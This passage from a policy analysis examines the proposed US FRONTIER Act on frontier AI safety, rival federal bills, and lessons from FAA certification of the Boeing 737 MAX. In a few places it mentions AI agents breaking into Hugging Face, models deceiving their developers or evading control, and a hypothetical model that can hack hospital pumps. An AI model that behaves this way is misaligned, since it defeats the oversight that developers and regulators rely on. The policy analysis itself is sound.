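Critics of the clause responded quickly. On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize" it in court. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, also opposed the clause, as did some people who liked the rest of the draft. Bullock, in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed but judged it "net-negative as written" because of its preemption. Two software trade groups supported the draft. Other critics in industry objected to the half that safety advocates wanted, complaining of an "aggressive auditing regime," according to the Washington Examiner's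 *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

The draft could have gone to as many as eight House committees if Obernolte and Trahan had filed it as a single bill. Instead, they split it up. Most of its contents went into eleven bills that cleared the House Science Committee in July, and the safety rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925).

### Who the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Its financial tests cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies, so a laboratory inside a large corporation can meet them even if it earns little itself.

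| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a compliance auditor every year; register with Commerce |
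| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed verifier |

Suppose Tern Labs, the imaginary maker of the infusion-pump model, has had $4 billion in revenue in three years and spent $15 billion on AI development. It meets the top tier's spending test but not its revenue test. An auditor would check each year whether Tern followed its own safety framework, but Tern would not have to hire a verifier to judge whether the framework was good enough. If the framework overlooked medical devices, Tern could pass its audit without fixing the pump problem, unless federal minimum rules for frameworks covered it.

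The Commerce official in charge could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with fewer calculations, only Congress could bring those models under the rules.

### What the verifier must determine

The licensed verifier must assess whether the developer's framework, management, monitoring and repairs achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation."

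A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could foreseeably help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by helping with a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. An attack on one hospital's pumps that killed ten people would fall below the threshold, and so would 30 separate attacks that killed two people each.

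The bill defines mitigation as acceptable when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. One way to write this, though the bill contains no formula, is that a model passes if

Σ pᵢbᵢ > Σ qⱼhⱼ,

where pᵢ is the chance of a benefit worth bᵢ and qⱼ is the chance of a catastrophe that does hⱼ in harm.

This test could be easy to pass. A model that brings $20 billion a year in benefits and has a 5 percent yearly chance of causing a $100 billion disaster would pass, because its expected harm is $5 billion a year. If a $50 million safeguard cut that chance to 2.5 percent, it would prevent $2.5 billion in expected harm each year, fifty times its cost, but the developer could pass without it. Courts that judge negligence often ask whether a further precaution was worth its cost, which would be a better test here. The definition does not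 require this, but the Commerce Department's rules could add it.

The probabilities are an even bigger difficulty, because nobody has a reliable method for estimating them.

The bill lets verifiers choose their own methods, but each must submit a plan of its benchmarks and procedures to get a license. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, praises this flexibility, which would spare Congress from writing technical standards into a law it might not revise for a decade. But the official who grants the license must find every element of the plan adequate, so the government would still need its own experts.

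### A report that goes to two places

If Tern grew into the top tier, its verifier would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, including those for models that Tern used only internally. The cycle would then run as follows:

1. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to Commerce and to Tern at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, Tern tells the verifier what it will do about the recommended repairs.
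3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives an opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, Tern sends Commerce a summary with the verifier's opinion and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

Sending the report to both at once is one of the best features of the bill, because Tern could not veto it the way Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its risk report. If Tern redacted too much of the public copy, the Justice Department or a participating state attorney general could ask Commerce to review the redactions.

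The bill does not require Tern to make the repairs, but it does require the Commerce Department to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Depending on those rules, Tern might be able to reply that it disagrees about the pumps, accept a bad opinion from the verifier, and launch. The verifier cannot stop a launch. If it finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can stop the launch.

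### Who licenses the verifier, and who pays

Under the June draft, CAISI would have licensed the verifiers. The FRONTIER Act gives the job to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that a single line in the definitions creates the post. The official would have 180 days to write the main rules, but the bill sets no budget for the work. It provides only for fees from large developers, which cover the cost of registering them. CAISI's experience with hiring suggests how hard the work could be on a small appropriation.

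Each developer would choose its own verifier and presumably pay it. The FRONTIER Act lacks the random assignment and pooled fees of Gujarat's reformed pollution audits. It lets the Under Secretary order an additional assessment to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings, which could work as a recheck if the office had money and used the power often. The Under Secretary must also write conflict-of-interest rules, and could perhaps limit the fees that developers pay.

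A verifier would lose its license if the models it approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the developer had ignored its warning about the problem. Victims of a catastrophe could sue the verifier only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which they would have to prove with clear and convincing evidence. The FRONTIER Act differs in this from Dean Ball's plan for private certifiers, which would shield the developer, rather than the verifier, from some lawsuits. Some protection for verifiers makes sense, because few firms would want to examine frontier models if one mistake could expose them to a claim for billions. But with near-total immunity, a verifier's main reason to be careful would be the risk of losing its license.

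The shortage of qualified verifiers could delay the whole system. A developer's duty to hire a verifier begins a year after Commerce first licenses one that can take on a client, so the duty would never start if nobody qualified. If the bill became law in March 2027 and Commerce issued the first license that December, developers would have until December 2028 to hire one.

### Reports, penalties and emergency orders

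Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on a new model by the time the model is released. It would also have to tell Commerce within 72 hours about a serious incident, such as the theft of model weights, loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. The bill doesn't define loss of control, but the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would probably have counted. About every three months, large developers would have to send Commerce a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Most violations would carry a penalty of up to $1 million, and each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate violation. State attorneys general who opted in could sue to collect the penalties.

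The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use, but only in response to an imminent catastrophic risk. The first order would be provisional. The developer would normally get advance notice and a chance to fix the problem, and it could ask for a hearing where the government would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days and require written findings, which Commerce would have to make again for each renewal. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could carry up to ten years in prison.

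Under the bill, no other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This provision looks like a response to June 2026, when export controls took two Anthropic models offline with no detailed public explanation. The bill would have entitled Anthropic to reasons and a hearing, but not necessarily a quicker release. The actual controls ended on June 30, while a provisional order served on June 12 could have lasted until July 27, and courts could have reviewed it only on constitutional grounds. Officials might also avoid the new procedure by citing a lesser danger. Based on Anthropic's description, the jailbreak that led to the June controls would be unlikely to have met the standard of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

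### What would happen to state law

The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is narrower than the draft's. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports, and disclosure about catastrophic risks. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors, regulate the people and companies that use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. The voluntary certifier programs in California and Connecticut would probably survive, because they don't require developers to do anything.

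On the other hand, the FRONTIER Act's clause has no end date, so Congress would have to pass another law to give the states their power back. The draft's override would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it.

California could also argue that the word "new" excludes SB 53 from the clause because the law is an existing obligation. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, so her office plainly meant the clause to cover them. A court might follow the summary, or it might apply the clause as written.

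Americans for Responsible Innovation considered the bill an improvement on the draft but still objected to the preemption. Its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also faulted the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report a violation. An employee could report an incident through the confidential channel open to the public, but the bill would not stop the company from firing the employee for doing so. The June draft had included protection against retaliation.

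### OpenAI's partial support

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told lawmakers at a Washington roundtable that the company supported the bill's requirement for assessments by outside organizations. A spokesperson said OpenAI had not endorsed the whole bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that the company had never before backed a federal mandate of this kind.

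OpenAI gave up fairly little by offering this support, since it had already promised to use outside evaluators and a law would put its rivals under the same burden. The support still helps the bill's sponsors, because opponents who claim that no developer could accept compulsory audits now have to explain why one of the largest is asking for them.

### Competing plans

OpenAI and Anthropic have their own plans for federal law, and members of Congress have several more. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would bar the sale of advanced systems until they met safety criteria in a testing program run by the Energy Department, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The U.S.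 Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) describes the program's purpose as giving Congress test data to base later rules on.

Anthropic privately circulated a draft bill among members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that, under the draft, the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term risk about as large as those in the FRONTIER Act. All other agencies would lose the power to suspend a model. The draft is much milder than Dario Amodei's June proposal for a federal agency, and it would have ruled out that month's export controls on Anthropic's models.

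| Proposal | Who sets the standard? | Who checks? | What can hold back a model? | What happens to state law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Commerce sets minimum rules; verifiers choose methods | Compliance auditors and licensed verifiers | An emergency order from Commerce | Gives way in three areas |
| OpenAI's blueprint | A stronger CAISI, with common industry standards | Third-party auditors | A condition on federal purchases | OpenAI wants national requirements |
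| Anthropic's draft bill | Developers, in published safety plans | Evaluators registered with Commerce | A court order that Commerce requests | Gives way on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | The Energy Department | The Energy Department, with some outside evaluators | Failure to meet the safety criteria | No clause overriding it |
| SAFE AI Act outline | The federal government | Government evaluators inside the companies | Emergency authority over dangerous models | Stronger state laws survive |

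Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy are behind the SAFE AI Act. They published an outline on November 19 and were still collecting comments on the text, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Maloy's support shows that at least one Republican will accept a federal law that leaves states free to go further.

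Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10 with a Republican co-sponsor. It would require developers to submit covered models to the National Security Agency for review before release. The review would take 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* cites his view that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. He is right about clearances, but the agency could also have too few testers, and a 30-day deadline would not solve that problem.

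The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's blueprint because its key requirements, including outside audits and severe-risk evaluations, depend on methods that do not exist yet. The same criticism applies to most of these plans. A law could still be useful before the methods are ready, for instance by requiring access and incident reports. Attaching legal consequences to a verdict of "acceptable" that early would be riskier.

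### Why the bill stalled

The evidence is strongest for preemption as the cause of the deadlock. Many of the people who wanted federal safety rules opposed the June draft solely because of preemption. In November, Trahan proposed letting stronger state laws survive. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that her partner, Obernolte, had not signed on to her changes and that she might advance the bill without him. Her rewrite also contained stricter safety duties, so preemption may not have been his only objection. But the White House and much of the industry have treated a single set of national rules as the main reason to pass a federal law, and her version would not provide one.

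Rivalry in Congress has made agreement harder. The leaders of the House Democrats' commission on AI said that the June draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue." They included Ted Lieu, who had led the earlier bipartisan task force on AI with Obernolte. Gottheimer is a founding co-chair of the commission. The FRONTIER Act went to two committees, Energy and Commerce and then Science, as LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records. Its sponsors had some influence on the first, since two of the four members who joined Obernolte and Trahan on the draft sit on it, as IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* noted. Committee boundaries slowed the bill and gave several ambitious members reason to write their own, but they do not seem to have killed it.

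The evidence of White House opposition is clearer for state laws than for this bill. The letter to Utah was blunt, but no similar statement about H.R. 9925 has come to light. A veto threat would still not be surprising, because the administration dislikes prescriptive rules and new regulators, and the bill would restrict the president's power over frontier models. However, the accord Trump signed in September mentions turning its steps into law. This uncertainty may be enough to slow Republicans down, since few would want to vote for mandatory audits and then learn that Trump opposed them.

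Industry has spent heavily on AI politics. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees whose backers include the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Spending on this scale can make members of Congress cautious long before any advertisements run. But there is no good public evidence that it decided the fate of the FRONTIER Act, and industry lobbying does not always succeed. CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May, but he signed it.

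Timing explains much of the deadlock. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill on July 23, shortly before the summer recess in an election year. In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing when the House returned in November and perhaps a floor vote in December. By late November Trahan was rewriting the central clause, and the full text of the new version was not public. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then dies, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

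### After the midterms

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and will have a Senate majority of 56 to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. They can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but they need four Republicans in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and, if everyone voted, about 31 House Republicans.

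Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56 percent of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers. These results are a mandate to do something about AI, but voters angry about electricity bills may have no opinion on licensed verifiers. Congress could easily spend the time and attention that a safety bill needs on data centers instead.

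Democrats have not settled who will lead on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become House speaker, had not ruled out a select committee on AI as of October, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer kept his position as Democratic leader on December 1. His challenger, Chris Van Hollen, had backed a joint committee on AI, and Schumer has not said whether he supports one. A new bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House has more than two dozen members, but a caucus cannot send a bill to the floor.

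Trahan is in a stronger position than before the election. Her rewrite would replace the July bill's override of state laws with a federal floor, which would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

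If federal law sets a floor, somebody has to decide whether a state's law is more protective. Suppose a state gives developers 24 hours to report an incident but covers only incidents that hurt someone. The federal bill allows 72 hours but includes some cases where nobody was hurt, so each law is stricter in one respect. A court could compare the laws clause by clause and enforce the stricter part of each, or compare them as a whole and strike one down. Unless Congress specifies the method, developers would face years of lawsuits in addition to possibly fifty different sets of state rules.

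There may be more room for a deal than the slogans suggest. On November 22 the National Governors Association proposed that the federal government oversee risks of national and international scope and that states govern how AI is used in areas they already oversee, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. That is fairly close to the split in the July bill. Fiefia, the Utah Republican, also thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, though he opposes broad preemption. Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, told the same panel that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective," according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). Many of these people might accept a strong federal standard that displaced state rules only on frontier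 safety, and only once federal verifiers were at work, but nobody has introduced such a bill.

States are unlikely to wait for Congress. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November and won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Fiefia won a seat in the Utah Senate after beating a sitting senator in the primary by more than two to one. He plans to bring his safety bill back in the coming session.

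## Aircraft certification and the proposal for a federal AI agency

Under the FRONTIER Act, private verifiers would do most of the judging of models, and the Commerce Secretary could stop a model only in an emergency. On June 10, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for oversight closer to that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve an airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers. But the FAA lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, investigators partly blamed the FAA's supervision of those employees.

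### What Amodei proposed

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that the transparency laws Anthropic had supported in three states were no longer enough. He thought that nobody in 2024 knew enough about the dangers to write precise rules, but that Mythos had since made the danger from hacking clear. He wanted outsiders to test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. The testers could work for a public agency or for private bodies that the government authorized and inspected.

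Participation in Hassabis's industry-funded body would be voluntary at first, while Amodei's testing would be compulsory from the start and a public agency would make the final decision. OpenAI's blueprint resembles aircraft certification least because, as the Institute for Security and Technology points out, its evaluator could not block a release.

The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's figure, provided that their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. Each developer would have to have an independent evaluator read its unredacted risk report and publish a review of it. To stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator, agencies could rate the evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Random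 assignment was one of the changes in the Gujarat experiment.

The framework is milder than the comparison with airplanes suggests. A developer would not need approval before releasing a model. The agency would look for four violations:

1. The developer has not completed or published the required documents.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
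4. The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe.

Lawmakers could let the agency impose fines or block further releases itself, or they could require it to ask a court, as in the draft bill that Anthropic later circulated. One optional safeguard, "cabined discretion," would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of the risk.

Anthropic had good reason to worry about officials acting arbitrarily, since the Commerce Department imposed its export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after the essay appeared.

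Amodei returned to the subject on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which added evaluators stationed inside companies and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. The proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, though sympathetic, doubted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the testing and auditing would have any force.

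### Boeing employees who act for the government

Federal law lets the FAA delegate the testing and inspection required for a certificate to qualified private people. Since 2005, the FAA has authorized whole companies under its Organization Designation Authorization program. An authorized company sets up a unit of employees who make findings for the FAA. A finding is a formal judgment that part of an aircraft meets a particular regulation. The company pays the unit's members, but they answer to the FAA for this work, as the law firm Adams and Reese explains.

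Suppose Boeing designs new brakes for a jet.

1. Boeing's engineers test the brakes and compare the results with the FAA's rule on stopping.
2. A member of the unit, who also works for Boeing, checks the results and finds that the brakes comply.
3. The unit sends the FAA its data and a statement supporting certification.
4. The FAA reviews the package and the unit's work. If it agrees, it issues a type certificate, which approves the design.
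5. When Boeing finishes a plane, an inspector from the FAA or the unit issues an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that this particular plane is safe to operate.

The FAA can keep any finding for itself, so the important decision is how much of the second step to hand over, and it has handed over a great deal. A Transportation Department audit (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2015) reported that one manufacturer approved about 90 percent of the design decisions for its own aircraft. The FAA delegated this much because the industry was so large, with some 1,600 approved manufacturers and more than 200,000 aircraft. The same audit, published three years before the first 737 MAX crash, found that the FAA had no thorough way to work out how many people it needed to oversee the companies' units.

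| Question | Anthropic's framework | FAA aircraft certification |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | Developers, in safety frameworks; the agency could set standards for evaluators | The FAA |
| Who does the checking? | Independent evaluators, and perhaps later a public agency | Often the manufacturer's authorized employees |
| Who pays? | Undecided; public money or a common industry fund are options | The manufacturer pays its unit; the government pays the FAA's staff |
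| Is joining compulsory? | Yes, above the thresholds | Certification is; setting up a unit is not |
| What happens to a firm that refuses or fails? | Fines, and possibly a block on releases | No certificate, so the plane cannot carry passengers |
| Who oversees the overseer? | The courts | Congress, the inspector general and the courts |

### The software on the 737 MAX

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them farther forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep maneuvers. To offset this, it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically tilted part of the tail to bring the nose down.

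The plane had two sensors that measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one. If that sensor failed, the software could force down the nose of a plane that was flying normally. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2020) considered this reliance on a single sensor contrary to both an FAA requirement and long-standing engineering principles.

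On October 29, 2018, the MCAS flight-control software on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX in Indonesia repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down as the pilots tried to pull it up. The plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa after the same sequence began, killing 157.

### What the FAA knew

The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but much of what it knew was out of date. Boeing's early safety documents said MCAS could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and extended MCAS to low speeds. Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided what training pilots needed later told the inspector general that they had not known.

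Boeing had a commercial reason to play MCAS down. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training for the MAX. House investigators obtained minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting that record a plan to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and training. A Boeing employee authorized to act for the FAA agreed to the plan. Boeing later asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. Many pilots first heard of the software after the Lion Air crash.

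The safety analysis also assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the employees who represented the FAA knew about this and did not report it.

The FAA had delegated much of the review of MCAS to Boeing's unit because the system did not look especially new or dangerous. That judgment depended on information from Boeing, which had an interest in making MCAS look routine.

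The FAA already had the kind of power that Amodei wants for AI, and was slow to use it. After the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the Boeing 737 MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency reminded pilots how to handle the malfunction and let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. It grounded them three days after the second crash, by which time China and Europe had already done so.

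### What the reviews concluded

Democratic staff of the House committee investigated for 18 months. Their report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blamed faulty engineering assumptions, secretive management at Boeing and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (quoted in Lincoln Daily News, *Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes*).

A technical panel with members from NASA, the FAA and nine foreign aviation authorities had reached a narrower conclusion in October 2019, that the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate. Separate groups within the agency had received only fragments of information, so nobody assessed the system as a whole.

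Some reviewers blamed delegation, but a committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary reported in January 2020 that the delegation system was basically sound and that the FAA should improve it rather than dismantle it. This is compatible with the technical panel's finding that the FAA understood little of the work it had delegated.

### The reform law and the door plug

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and later changes to them, and may not interfere with their unit members' work for the agency. Before delegating work on a critical design feature, the FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave. Since January 2022, the FAA has approved new unit members at companies that design aircraft. Current law, as CustomsMobile reproduces it,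 assigns FAA advisors to unit members and requires an audit of each unit at least every seven years. That seems a long time for a unit that approves most of a company's designs.

The act also ordered a new expert review of the units. In February 2024, the review panel reported that Boeing's reorganization of its unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still punish members through salary decisions or furlough rankings.

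A month before the review came out, a panel covering an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in midair. Nobody died. Investigators found that Boeing workers had removed the panel for a repair and reinstalled it without the four bolts that held it in place. The FAA capped production of the MAX and sought $3.1 million in fines (Fortune, 2025), less than half an hour of Boeing's 2024 revenue, for this and other alleged violations over about six months.

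The door failure suggests that taking work back from the company is not enough by itself. FAA inspectors had issued the airworthiness certificate for every new MAX since the grounding, including this one, but a final inspection would not easily reveal missing bolts behind a cabin wall.

### How much authority Boeing holds now

Boeing has since regained most of the delegated work it lost. In May 2025 the FAA renewed the authorization of Boeing's unit for three years. That September it let the unit resume issuing some airworthiness certificates for the MAX and 787, with Boeing and government inspectors alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) announced that both groups of inspectors had comparable findings about production quality over the next eight months, and that Boeing could issue the certificates for all new planes of both types starting July 20, 2026.

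The alternating weeks were a sensible test, and better than the FAA's attempt to restore Boeing's authority in 2023. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* recounts that the inspector general found officials had no objective criteria for that decision. The alternating weeks still had limits, because Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was comparing results, and the comparison could not reveal defects that both groups missed.

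The FAA has been more cautious about designs. When it approved the MAX 7 in August, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and other safety-critical areas. The MAX 10, which Boeing unveiled in 2017 and the FAA approved on October 20, is the first airliner to meet the 2020 law in full, according to CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10, deliveries to commence* (2026).

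### Would an AI agency know what to ask?

An AI agency could not spend nine years reviewing a model, and it would probably have too few testers to examine every model thoroughly, so it would be tempted to rely on the developer's staff. Suppose the agency authorizes two engineers at Tern Labs, the imaginary maker of the infusion-pump model, to test the model on its behalf. In September they truthfully report that the model cannot break into hospital equipment. Tern keeps training it, and by late October the model succeeds in one attempt out of five. Unless someone is required to send a new report, the agency will be relying on results for an earlier version, much as FAA engineers relied on a description that gave MCAS about a quarter of its final range.

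The FAA's engineers had the legal power to demand Boeing's data and the training to understand it, but they didn't know there was anything to ask for. An AI agency might have the same problem, and its staff might also lack the training to understand the data.

The counterargument is that American passenger airlines went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a crash that killed more than one person, while manufacturers' employees did much of the certification work. View from the Wing, an airline blog, argues that manufacturers have the expertise. By its rough count, the FAA has 400 certification engineers and Boeing has at least 40,000. Even if those numbers are well off, the FAA could not redo Boeing's work, and it might check everything badly if it refused to delegate.

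The U.S. safety record shows that flying can be very safe under delegation. It is weaker evidence that delegation made flying safe, since pilot training, air traffic control and decades of accident investigation all contributed. The record also excludes both 737 MAX crashes, because the airlines were foreign. An FAA engineer can apply most of what they learned from judging one wing to the next, while a test of an AI model's hacking ability can be obsolete within a year.

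Anthropic's framework avoids one weakness of the aviation system, because its evaluators would not be the developer's employees, but cabined discretion would introduce a worse one. If Tern's evaluator declared the model safe and the agency's own engineers then used it to disable pumps in a hundred simulated hospitals, the agency could not act unless it showed that the evaluator had been unqualified or short of time or access. The agency could therefore understand a danger and be powerless to stop it, whereas the FAA failed to stop the MAX partly because it didn't understand the danger.

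The framework also suggests that the government learn to do the evaluations itself, at first alongside the private evaluators. The agency could then retest some models independently and compare results, as the FAA did with Boeing's inspectors, provided the agency was also free to act on its findings.
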